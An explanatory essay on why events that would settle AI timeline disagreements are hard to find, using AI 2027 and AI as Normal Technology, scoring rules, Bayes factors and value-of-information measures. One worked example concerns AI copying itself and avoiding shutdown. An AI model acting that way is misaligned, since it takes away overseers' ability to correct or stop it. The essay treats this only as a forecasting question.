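# Why It Is Hard to Find Events That Would Settle Disagreements About AI Timelines

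## What would it take for an event to settle a disagreement about AI timelines?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop where people with opposed views of the future of AI spent two days looking for near-term disagreements that they held strongly. They found none, although they disagree wildly about the long run, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that three of them and their co-authors wrote for Asterisk that November.

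### AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution over dates, where F(t) is the probability that the event will have happened by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F(t) passes one half, and the mode is the most likely year.

A forecast's median can be far from its mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI overtakes all humans at all tasks during 2027, which was the forecasters' mode. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as top humans, faster and more cheaply) was 2028, while Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031. By November 2025, the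 medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. A forecaster with a median of 2035 gives roughly even odds that 2035 will end without Strong AGI, so that outcome would count only mildly against the forecast.

Forecasters revise their timelines both earlier and later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after publishing the model behind the forecast. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered a more demanding milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all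 now thought it likely to arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed the work much.

Other well-informed people give far later dates. At about the same time as *AI 2027* appeared, two researchers at the institute Epoch AI gave an interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Steve Newman, a co-founder of the start-up that became Google Docs, wrote in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025) that he could not see how the two related to each other. He thought the two groups were equally qualified.

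Much of the spread in timelines comes from different views of a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research and each advance speeds up the next. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, traces the expectation that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to the belief that this loop will occur. People who expect the loop to start soon and keep going have short timelines. Those who expect a shortage of computing power, real-world data or time for trial and error to hold it back have long ones, or doubt that the loop will matter much outside the AI companies.

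### The two camps

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI companies to automate their own research and progress to then accelerate dramatically. The group thinks that, more likely than not, this will produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every domain) within about a decade, and the world will then change faster and further than it did in the Industrial Revolution.

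"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and that its effects will spread about as gradually. People get the benefits and harms of AI when they deploy it, and deployment has to wait for habits, organisations and laws to change, however fast the systems improve. In a set of slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

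The two sides are partly predicting the timing of different things. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will gain a certain ability and expects the effects to follow quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict when the effects will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that progress in ability will stall, so it is harder than it first appears to prove either side wrong with the next AI system, whether or not that system is impressive.

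### Why nobody wants to wait

If developers build and deploy Strong AGI within the next decade, that would settle most of the disagreement about AI timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their joint essay in Asterisk that their view will have failed or lost its use if this happens. But the answer would then come too late for anyone who had to prepare.

*When AI Builds AI*, the report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) on the CSET workshop, describes how research might speed up enormously inside AI companies while outsiders noticed little, until the resulting systems began to act in the world and their impact was suddenly very large. Participants differed widely on how likely this was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that it called for preparation now. Reacting too strongly could also do harm. Newman, writing in Second Thoughts, hoped AI would bring better health care and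 a personal tutor for every child, and feared that unnecessary restrictions could cripple such uses.

Distant questions also distort forecasters' incentives. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a question on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. If it does, a prize for having forecast it will be worth very little to the winner, so forecasters have an incentive to answer no.

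Hence the search for an earlier event, one whose outcome would tell people something about the later one.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question concerns a future event and has a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters state probabilities before the deadline. Afterwards, someone applies the rule and announces the answer, called the resolution, and the forecasters receive scores.

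A common scoring method for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If a forecaster stated a probability q, the penalty is (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 70% incurs a penalty of 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not. The squaring has a purpose. Suppose that the forecaster privately believes the probability to be p but announces q. The penalty to expect is

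p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when q equals p. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost points on average, so the best policy is to state what one believes. Sempere notes a drawback: scoring rules with this aim often discourage forecasters from sharing information with one another.

The forecasting website Metaculus gave a well-formed example in its tournament on AI progress when it asked how many papers on natural language processing would appear on the preprint server arXiv between 14 January 2021 and 14 January 2030. The period has a fixed end, the archive is public, and two people with opposing forecasts should still arrive at nearly the same count.

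"Will AI go well?" is a badly formed question because it has no deadline and doesn't specify a standard of comparison. The same future may be good compared with human extinction and poor compared with the best that humanity could have achieved. "Will AI reach human level?" is hardly better. Sempere's fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely.

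Forecasters call turning a vague claim into something observable "operationalisation", and it is laborious even for modest claims. To measure computing operations per dollar, for example, somebody has to decide what numerical precision the operations must have, and whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The dollar figure is also unclear when a chip-maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip-maker's chips. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the last two years, carried out a training run within a factor of a hundred of the largest ever at the time. That definition is usable only while somebody keeps good records of the largest training runs.

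A question can pass all of these tests and still not help settle a disagreement about timelines. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 could easily give the same forecast for the number of language-processing papers, and learning the total would probably not change either person's view of the next fifty years.

### Cruxes, worldviews and structural breaks

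That question isn't connected to a crux, which is a claim or event that would change someone's view on the larger question if it were settled. Cruxes differ from person to person, so one side's whole argument may depend on a claim that hardly matters to the other side's.

People can disagree about whether an event would settle their dispute. One example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a repeating loop. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project called it the key point of disagreement between the two sides and expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that it was not a crux for them. They argued that the obstacles that matter most lie outside the AI system, and that no improvement in its design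 will remove them. Yet they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement was achieved. It is therefore something of a crux for them too, though a weaker one than for their opponents, which shows that cruxes come in degrees and that people can misjudge their own.

The two sides pick out different cruxes because each has its own worldview, a connected set of assumptions, concepts and ways of reading evidence from which its forecasts follow. Narayanan and Kapoor add vocabulary, methods and possibly values to the list, and stress that the parts reinforce each other. For example, in their debates, the *AI 2027* group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much as it did in 2025. When asked to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline, because they think such detailed scenarios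 make sense only to someone who already shares the *AI 2027* group's worldview. The group sees this refusal as a defect in Narayanan and Kapoor's theory.

How tightly a person's beliefs are connected affects what kind of event could change their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. If so, small surprises should change their views very little, but a large enough one should change them a great deal.

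One assumption that divides the worldviews is whether to expect a structural break, meaning a change after which present trends, measures or institutions no longer hold. *AI 2027* includes one. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithmic improvement and test results for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 they projected faster progress, because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. They thought events from that point could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in their scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a rapid take-off. A forecaster who expects a break can therefore agree with one who doesn't about every trend up to the year before the break.

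### Three conditions

An event narrows a disagreement about timelines only if

1. the two sides give it different probabilities beforehand,
2. at least one side would change its view of the long run because of it, and
3. both sides can agree afterwards on whether it happened.

The forecasters need to have given the event different probabilities, because otherwise the outcome favours neither of them. If one says 60% and the other 62%, and the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.16 and about 0.14, a difference too small to settle the disagreement. With forecasts of 20% and 80%, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.04. Finer measures of how well a question separates two forecasters exist, but none is much use on a question where they already agree.

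A bet can have a clear winner and still not settle the disagreement. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, readers disappointed by the model took a new interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two called this reaction strange, because their case for slow effects had never depended on weak models, and added that a breakthrough announced the next day should not count against them either. A bet on the quality of GPT-5 could therefore have had a clear winner without changing their view. Evidence can even push people further apart. AI as Normal Technology observes that as more data came out on how fast people are adopting AI, each side seemed to grow more certain of its own reading.

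Agreement on the outcome is a separate requirement, as the dispute over AI in medicine shows. AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and took this as a sign that AI was already spreading fast and bypassing institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that figure included the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both camps could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether medicine had adopted AI. A resolution rule fixes the answer to the question as written, but it cannot make both sides accept that the question captured their disagreement.

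The problem is worse for AGI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that we may not know whether anyone has built it even after the fact. The AI Futures Project's milestones avoid some of the vagueness but can be hard to check. The Automated Coder milestone depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI. Companies do not normally face that choice, so an outsider would have to infer the answer from hiring, spending and whatever staff were willing to reveal.

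Events that meet some of these conditions tend to fail others. Near-term, countable events, such as the number of papers in an archive, are easy to resolve, but the camps tend not to disagree about them. Strong AGI within ten years is a point of sharp disagreement and would change minds, but it would come late, and the camps might dispute whether it had arrived. The automation of AI research looks like a better candidate than either, because one side's forecast depends mostly on it and the other side admits that its own position would be weaker if the feedback loop took hold. But people outside the AI companies might not be able to observe it. When Toner and colleagues reported on the CSET workshop in January 2026, public knowledge of this automation depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to release.

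## How can one measure whether a question separates two forecasters?

If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 55% and 45%, the outcome will be only weak evidence for one forecaster over the other. If they give it 90% and 10%, the outcome will be strong evidence. One can use Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability, to measure this difference.

### The evidence in a single answer

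The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an onlooker thinks that one of two forecasters, A and B, has the right probabilities, but doesn't know which. A near-term event, C, then happens. The onlooker's new odds are

odds on A afterwards = odds on A beforehand × (A's probability for C ÷ B's probability for C).

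Statisticians call the ratio in brackets a Bayes factor. If A gave C an 80% chance, B gave it 20%, and C happens, the factor is 4, so an onlooker who started at even odds now has odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A. If C doesn't happen, the onlooker compares the 20% and 80% chances that A and B gave to that outcome, and ends with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of B.

Bayes factors from independent questions multiply. Adding is more convenient, so people often take base-2 logarithms of the factors and measure the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, so a Bayes factor of 4 is two bits and a factor of 10 is about 3.32 bits.

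The difference between two forecasters' log scores equals the evidence in bits. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. When C happens, A scores log₂ 0.8, or −0.32, and B scores log₂ 0.2, or −2.32. A's score is higher by 2, which matches the two bits of evidence in A's favour.

The Brier score lacks this property, and the difference matters most for unlikely events. Suppose A gave an event 2%, B gave it 1%, and it happened. Their Brier penalties would be almost the same, at 0.960 and 0.980, even though the onlooker's odds on A should double. The log score also has a drawback, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus has used log scoring as part of its site's score, together with a rule that works like betting.

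### How much evidence to expect

Anyone choosing a question wants to know in advance how much evidence it is likely to produce. That depends on who is right. Say that A gives C a probability of p, B gives it q, and A is right. Then C will happen with probability p and produce log₂(p/q) bits in A's favour. Otherwise it will produce log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits, and a negative number here counts in favour of B. The average is

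KL(p‖q) = p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two forecasts. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so a forecaster with the right probabilities should do better than the other, on average, whenever their forecasts differ. The measure is also standard outside forecasting. McKeigue calls it the expected weight of evidence, or the expected information for discrimination, in *pmckeigue/wevid*, a software package for measuring how well a statistical predictor tells cases from controls.

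If two forecasters give 55% and 45%, the expected evidence from the question is only about 0.029 bits. Moving an onlooker from even odds to 10 to 1 takes 3.32 bits, or about 115 independent questions like this one. Even then, there is about one chance in seven that the answers, taken together, favour the forecaster who was wrong.

Questions on which the forecasts are 90% and 50% separate the forecasters much faster. If the 90% is right, each question yields about 0.53 bits of evidence on average, so six or seven questions are enough. If the 50% is right, each yields about 0.74 bits and four or five are enough, because each time the event fails to happen, it counts strongly against the forecaster who said 90%.

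When two forecasts are close together, the expected evidence from a question shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them. Forecasts of 60% and 62% yield about 0.0012 bits of expected evidence if the 62% is right. An onlooker would need around 2,700 such independent questions to expect odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the forecaster who said 62%, and nobody is likely to find that many about the next few years of AI.

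### Value of information

These calculations measure how well C tests the two forecasters' probabilities for C. They can't show whether C is a crux for either forecaster, because they leave out the distant outcome the two are arguing about.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposed measuring the "probativeness of questions" by testing how well forecasters could predict one another's judgments of it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a March 2024 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report by Tetlock, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, then presented two formulas for the value of a question. In these formulas, U stands for the distant outcome, which in the report was an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The same formulas work for any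 distant yes-or-no outcome, such as Strong AGI by a stated year.

They rely on conditional forecasts. P(U|C) is a forecaster's probability for U on the assumption that C happens, and P(U|not C) is the probability on the assumption that it doesn't. The value of information (VOI) of C to that forecaster is

VOI = P(C)·KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C)·KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U)).

VOI is how much the forecaster expects their log score on U to improve from learning the answer to C. A question has high VOI if the event has a real chance of happening and would change the forecaster's probability for U a lot. A shocking but almost impossible event has low VOI, as does a likely event that would not change the forecast.

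Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The question's VOI for her is 0.0045 with base-10 logarithms, which match the report's figures, or 0.015 bits.

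A figure like 0.0045 is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum possible value. Alice would learn the most from finding out whether U itself will happen. The value of learning that is the entropy of her forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is 0.217 on the same scale. The question about AI copying itself therefore has 2.1% of the maximum value.

The maximum VOI differs greatly from person to person. *Conditional Trees*, a later FRI report (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), describes a forecaster called Adeeb whose probability for U is one in a million. To be consistent, he must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises it to 0.1%. Almost every question therefore has a tiny VOI for him, and comparing him fairly with Alice requires expressing each person's VOI as a percentage of their maximum.

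McCaslin and colleagues interpret that percentage as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer removes. This is correct on average over the two answers, but not necessarily for each one. If AI does learn to copy itself, Alice moves from 20% to 28%, which is closer to 50%, so she becomes less certain about catastrophe.

### Value of discrimination

VOI is calculated for one person at a time. Two people could both learn a great deal from an answer and still disagree just as much, so FRI has a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how an answer would affect their disagreement.

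Let a be A's probability for U and b be B's. Their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a).

The two parts are what B would gain in log score by switching to A's forecast if A is right, and what A would gain by switching to B's if B is right. Now write a₁ and b₁ for their forecasts of U if C happens, and a₀ and b₀ for their forecasts if it doesn't. Then

VOD = D(a, b) − [p·D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − p)·D(a₀, b₀)].

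The term in brackets is the expected disagreement once the answer is known. Calculating it requires a probability p for C, and the two forecasters may not agree on one. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, found by multiplying A's odds on C by B's and taking the square root. They call the question a convergent crux when VOD is positive, because the forecasters should disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux when VOD is negative.

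In the worked example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%, with or without AGI. Bob gives 1% to AGI and 1% to catastrophe. He would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 60% if AGI arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Their disagreement about catastrophe starts at 1.28 on the base-10 scale, and would fall to zero with AGI and rise to about 1.5 without it. The compromise between Alice's odds on AGI (99 to 1) and Bob's (1 to 99) is even odds, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77. The VOD is the reduction from 1.28, about 0.52, or 40% of the original disagreement. Real questions did much worse. FRI's participants were eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and one of the best questions they found should reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

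The measure uses logarithms because Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If changes were measured in percentage points, nearly every question would look worthless for a forecaster who starts at 0.1%.

### What one event can do to a gap

Percentage points do have the merit that one can see where any narrowing comes from. Keep the same symbols, let pA and pB be the probabilities that A and B give to C, and suppose that A's forecast for U is higher than B's whichever way C turns out. The law of total probability requires that

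a = pA·a₁ + (1 − pA)·a₀, and
b = pB·b₁ + (1 − pB)·b₀.

Each person's present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after the two possible answers, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Otherwise, they would expect to change their mind in a known direction, and they might as well do so now.

A expects the gap after the answer to be

pA·(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − pA)·(a₀ − b₀).

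The terms in a₁ and a₀ add up to a. The terms in b₁ and b₀ would add up to b if they had B's weights, but A is using A's own, so they come to b + (pA − pB)(b₁ − b₀). Subtracting the result from the present gap, a − b, leaves the narrowing that A expects:

(pA − pB)(b₁ − b₀).

The same steps with B's weights give the narrowing that B expects:

(pA − pB)(a₁ − a₀).

A can't expect A's own forecast of U to rise or fall on average, so any narrowing A expects must come from a change in B's forecast. The amount depends on how much the two disagree about the probability of C and on how much B's forecast of U depends on the answer to C. If either is zero, A should expect no narrowing. So if both give C the same probability, neither can expect the answer to bring them closer, however much it would change their forecasts of U.

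Suppose U is Strong AGI by a certain year, A gives C a probability of 40%, and B gives it 10%.

| | A's forecast for U | B's forecast for U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If C happens | 32% | 4.6% | 27.4 points |
| If C does not happen | 12% | 0.6% | 11.4 points |

A expects a gap of 0.4 × 27.4 + 0.6 × 11.4 = 17.8 points, which is 1.2 points narrower than now. B expects 0.1 × 27.4 + 0.9 × 11.4 = 13 points, which is 6 points narrower. Each expects the gap to narrow because the other's forecast will change. A expects B's forecast to rise to 2.2% on average, and B expects A's to fall to 14%.

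A expects so little narrowing because B's initial forecast is so low. B's two conditional forecasts must average 1%, weighted by B's probabilities for C and not-C. Since B gives C a 10% chance, B's forecast can't exceed 10% even if C happens. With these probabilities for C, A would expect even the best possible question to narrow the gap by only 3 points.

More generally, if A thinks C is more likely than B does, A can't expect B's forecast to rise, on average, by a larger factor than the ratio of their probabilities for C. For A to expect B to move from 1% to 20%, A would have to think C at least twenty times as likely as B does. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, two people put the probability of human extinction from AI at 1% and 40%, and the probability that AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030 at 1% and 44%. Both would put extinction at 90% if that growth occurred.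 The growth question reaches 99.3% of the maximum VOD, but it does so because the two already disagree about the near-term event at least as much as they do about the distant one.

These formulas assume that A stays above B. If one of the answers would put B above A, they overstate how much the gap narrows, because the two still disagree when B is higher.

### How the two measures compare

In the example with forecasts of 20% and 1%, VOD is about 0.085, or 32% of the starting disagreement. If the gap is measured in percentage points, A expects it to shrink by 6% and B expects it to shrink by 32%. So A might rely on the VOD and overestimate how well the question would persuade B.

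Part of the difference comes from the compromise probability for C, 21%, which neither forecaster believes. The rest comes from the logarithms. If C happens, the gap grows from 19 points to 27.4, but D hardly changes, from 0.265 to 0.271, because B's odds on U rise almost fivefold while A's slightly less than double.

The measures do agree on the most important case, in which A and B give C the same probability. VOD is then zero or negative, so the question can't be a convergent crux. (The KL divergence is convex, so averaging two pairs of forecasts with the same weights can't produce a pair that is further apart than the original pairs are on average.) Suppose B, like A, gave C 40%, and would move to 1.9% if C happened and 0.4% if it didn't. The question would still be worth 5.9% of the maximum VOI to A, but the expected gap would stay at exactly 19 points and VOD would be slightly below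 zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate a crossed version of VOI that resembles the derivation in percentage points. They combine one group's conditional forecasts with the other group's probability for C to find how much each group expects the other to learn. In the example, A expects B to learn more than three times as much from the answer as B expects to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when a question ranks very differently on crossed VOI than on ordinary VOI, one group may have an opportunity to bet against the other.

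An onlooker might learn more from C than either forecaster would. Someone who started with even odds between A and B would average their forecasts for U and get 10.5%. If C happened, the odds would shift to 4 to 1 in favor of A, and the onlooker's forecast would rise to about 26.5%. If C didn't happen, the odds would shift to 3 to 2 in favor of B, and the forecast would fall to about 5.2%. So a question can be useful to undecided people even when it does little to reduce the disagreement between forecasters.

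### Correlated questions and small probabilities

The estimate of 115 questions was for independent questions, but questions about AI are rarely independent. A single powerful model, released early, could raise test scores, company revenue and the use of AI in programming at once, so a forecaster who got all three questions right would have shown good judgment about only one development.

Even weak correlation between questions greatly reduces the evidence they provide. If every pair among n questions has a correlation of r, they carry about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.1, the 115 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, or ten. Ten independent questions at 0.029 bits each provide 0.29 bits, enough to move an onlooker from even odds to about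 1.2 to 1. The formula is an approximation, but it suggests that no number of 55-to-45 questions would separate two forecasters if the answers were this correlated.

One can't simply add up the VOI or VOD of several questions, because the value of a second answer depends on the first. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several answers together, so we can't tell from their figures what a run of surprises would do to either group. McCaslin and colleagues did ask a group of superforecasters about combined answers to four questions. Four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers and ten have 1,024, which limits how many questions this approach can handle.

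Small probabilities can also lead to incoherent answers. B, who gives U a 1% chance and C a 10% chance, might say "12%" when asked for the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C doesn't happen would then have to be negative. People do make this mistake, and in one analysis McCaslin and colleagues left out three of an interviewee's answers because the probabilities were incoherent. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) and calculated P(U|not C) from them, so an error in any of the three would carry over into the fourth and could go unnoticed.

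Rounding can reduce a question's measured VOI to zero. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1%, and who would move to 0.14% if C happened, may well write down 0.1% both times. Most of the forecasts were also made quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues recommended about ten minutes for most of their questions, and some of the estimates McCaslin and colleagues collected took no more than a minute each.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much chance had affected their rankings by repeatedly drawing eleven people, with replacement, from the eleven members of each group and ranking the questions again. Among the people most worried about AI, the top question beat almost every other question in every sample. Among the sceptics, whose probabilities were tiny, the top question beat each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples, and much of the order lower down was mostly noise. A short list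 of the sceptics' leading questions may therefore be useful, but the exact order of the questions isn't informative.

Some critics object to using single probabilities at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes such estimates as speculation passed through "pseudo-quantification". CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die. In it, you know that at least one of the die's six sides has a star, and that as many as four might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this sort, and recommends mathematical methods that keep the two numbers separate. If AI forecasters are in a similar position, two people who know the same things might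 report 1/6 and 4/6. The formula for D would show a large disagreement between them, even though they have no difference in belief for an event to settle.

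## Why do forecasters with very different timelines agree about the next few years?

Forecasts for the next year or two mostly continue recent trends, and people with short and long timelines see the same trends. Those with short timelines expect a break from these trends soon, while those with long timelines expect it late or never. The futures they expect look much alike until that break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, once described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end.

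### Before the break

Take a near-term event C, such as an AI system reaching a certain test score by the end of next year. Suppose A and B agree that C has a probability of s if present trends last until the deadline, and r if the break comes first. They disagree only about how likely the break is in that time. A gives it a probability of hA and B gives it hB. Each forecaster's probability for C is then s + h(r − s), and the difference between them is

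pA − pB = (hA − hB)(r − s).

So the two forecasts for C differ by only a fraction of the disagreement about the break. Suppose A's median for the break is 5 years away, B's is 30 years away, and each thinks the yearly chance of a break stays constant until it happens. A's chance for the coming year is then 12.9% and B's is 2.3%. If s is 60% and r is 90%, A gives C a 63.9% chance and B gives it 60.7%. The expected evidence from the answer is about 0.003 bits, so an onlooker would need around a thousand independent questions like this one to reach odds of 10 to 1. The number may be higher still, because a break in November would hardly affect December's test scores, which brings r closer to s.

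According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), progress in the AI Futures Project's model should look exponential for some time, with each doubling taking as long as the one before. It should then become superexponential as AI approaches the Automated Coder milestone, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

Steady and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart early on. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to 4. If the time horizon starts at 3 hours and doubles every 4 months, it will be 24 hours after a year. If the first doubling takes 4 months but each later one takes 10% less time than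 the one before, it will be about 31 hours, and one unusually good model could produce a gap of that size. After two years the figures are 192 hours and roughly 1,250. The accelerating version reaches infinity after 40 months, so the formula has to fail before then, but the two forecasters would already be describing very different worlds.

Companies will automate AI research piece by piece, but that may not make the effects obvious any earlier than this. In the joint essay in Asterisk, even the *AI 2027* group expects partial automation to speed research up only moderately, because when AI takes over one part of the work, another part becomes the bottleneck and people move to that. The group expects research to accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of the work.

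The break also doesn't have to be a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation's role in AI development would increase gradually, with no single discontinuous moment. The AI Futures Project agreed, saying that its model contains very fast growth but no discontinuities. The two sides can therefore describe the next few years in nearly the same words, even though one of them expects explosive growth afterward.

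Older timeline models also show how forecasters can agree on a trend but disagree about a feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. She extrapolated computing power and algorithmic progress to estimate when that requirement would be met, and got a median of 2050. Two later models kept her method of setting the requirement but added the automation of AI research, which brought the date forward. A forecaster can accept all of Cotra's trends and still get an earlier date by adding this feedback loop, which has little effect until AI can do much of the research.

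### How much an uneventful year tells an onlooker

A year without a break is evidence for B, because B was more confident of it than A was. With a constant yearly chance, the probability of getting through t years without a break is 2^(−t/m), where m is the forecaster's median. After t uneventful years, the Bayes factor in B's favour is

2^(−t/30) ÷ 2^(−t/5) = 2^(t/5 − t/30) = 2^(t/6).

Each uneventful year therefore provides 1/5 − 1/30 = 1/6 of a bit of evidence for B's forecast over A's. It takes six years to double the odds in B's favor and about 20 to multiply them by 10, by which time A's original median is 15 years in the past. A may still hold the same forecast, because someone who is certain that the yearly chance is 12.9% will still put the median five years away after five uneventful years, or after twenty.

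A break would be much stronger evidence. If it came in the first year, it would shift the odds toward A by a factor of 5.7, or 2.5 bits. It would take fifteen uneventful years to shift the odds as far toward B.

Some real disagreements are about this wide. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil gave median estimates of how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. If Kokotajlo and Erdil had each assumed a constant yearly chance of such AI arriving, an onlooker who started with even odds between their forecasts would have favoured Erdil's by only 1.6 to 1 after three years without it. Reaching 10 to 1 would have taken almost 15 years without it.

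But few people with short timelines think the break is equally likely every year. They usually have a reason to expect it around a certain time, for example when AI becomes good enough at programming. Suppose A's median is still 5 years away, but A gives the first five years chances of 1%, 4%, 10%, 16% and 19%, the next five years chances of 16%, 12%, 8%, 5% and 3%, and all later years a combined 6%. B's forecast is unchanged.

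| Years without a break | Chance A gave to this, steady forecast | Odds on B | Chance A gave to this, peaked forecast | Odds on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 1.12 to 1 | 99% | 0.99 to 1 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.26 to 1 | 95% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 3 | 66% | 1.41 to 1 | 85% | 1.10 to 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.78 to 1 | 50% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 7 | 38% | 2.24 to 1 | 22% | 3.87 to 1 |
| 9 | 29% | 2.83 to 1 | 9% | 9.0 to 1 |
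| 10 | 25% | 3.17 to 1 | 6% | 13.2 to 1 |

With the peaked forecast, the first two years without the event provide almost no evidence against A, because A was as sure as B that nothing would happen then. The first year even counts very slightly in A's favour. The first three years together supply 0.13 bits of evidence against A, and the next six supply about 3. An onlooker's odds against A pass 10 to 1 during the tenth year, rather than after twenty years. So "nothing has happened yet" is a poor argument in 2027 against a forecast that peaks in 2030, but quite a good one in 2034.

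How strongly uneventful years can count against forecaster A depends on how much probability A gives to much later dates. If A gives 20% to a break coming after 2100 or never, the lack of a break this century can't count against A by more than 5 to 1. Real forecasts tend to have long tails like this.

When people revise their forecasts, they usually do so because of the speed of the trend, since the absence of a break in it tells them little. For example, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the writer reports starting the year with a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After seeing some of that year's progress, the writer cut these figures to 15% and 45%. Half of the probability removed from the years before 2029 moved to the next four years, so the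 revision did little to bring the forecast closer to that of someone who expects decades. Later, progress was faster than expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer treats one round of unexpectedly strong models as ordinary variation, but a second round soon afterwards as a reason to update.

### The joint essay of November 2025

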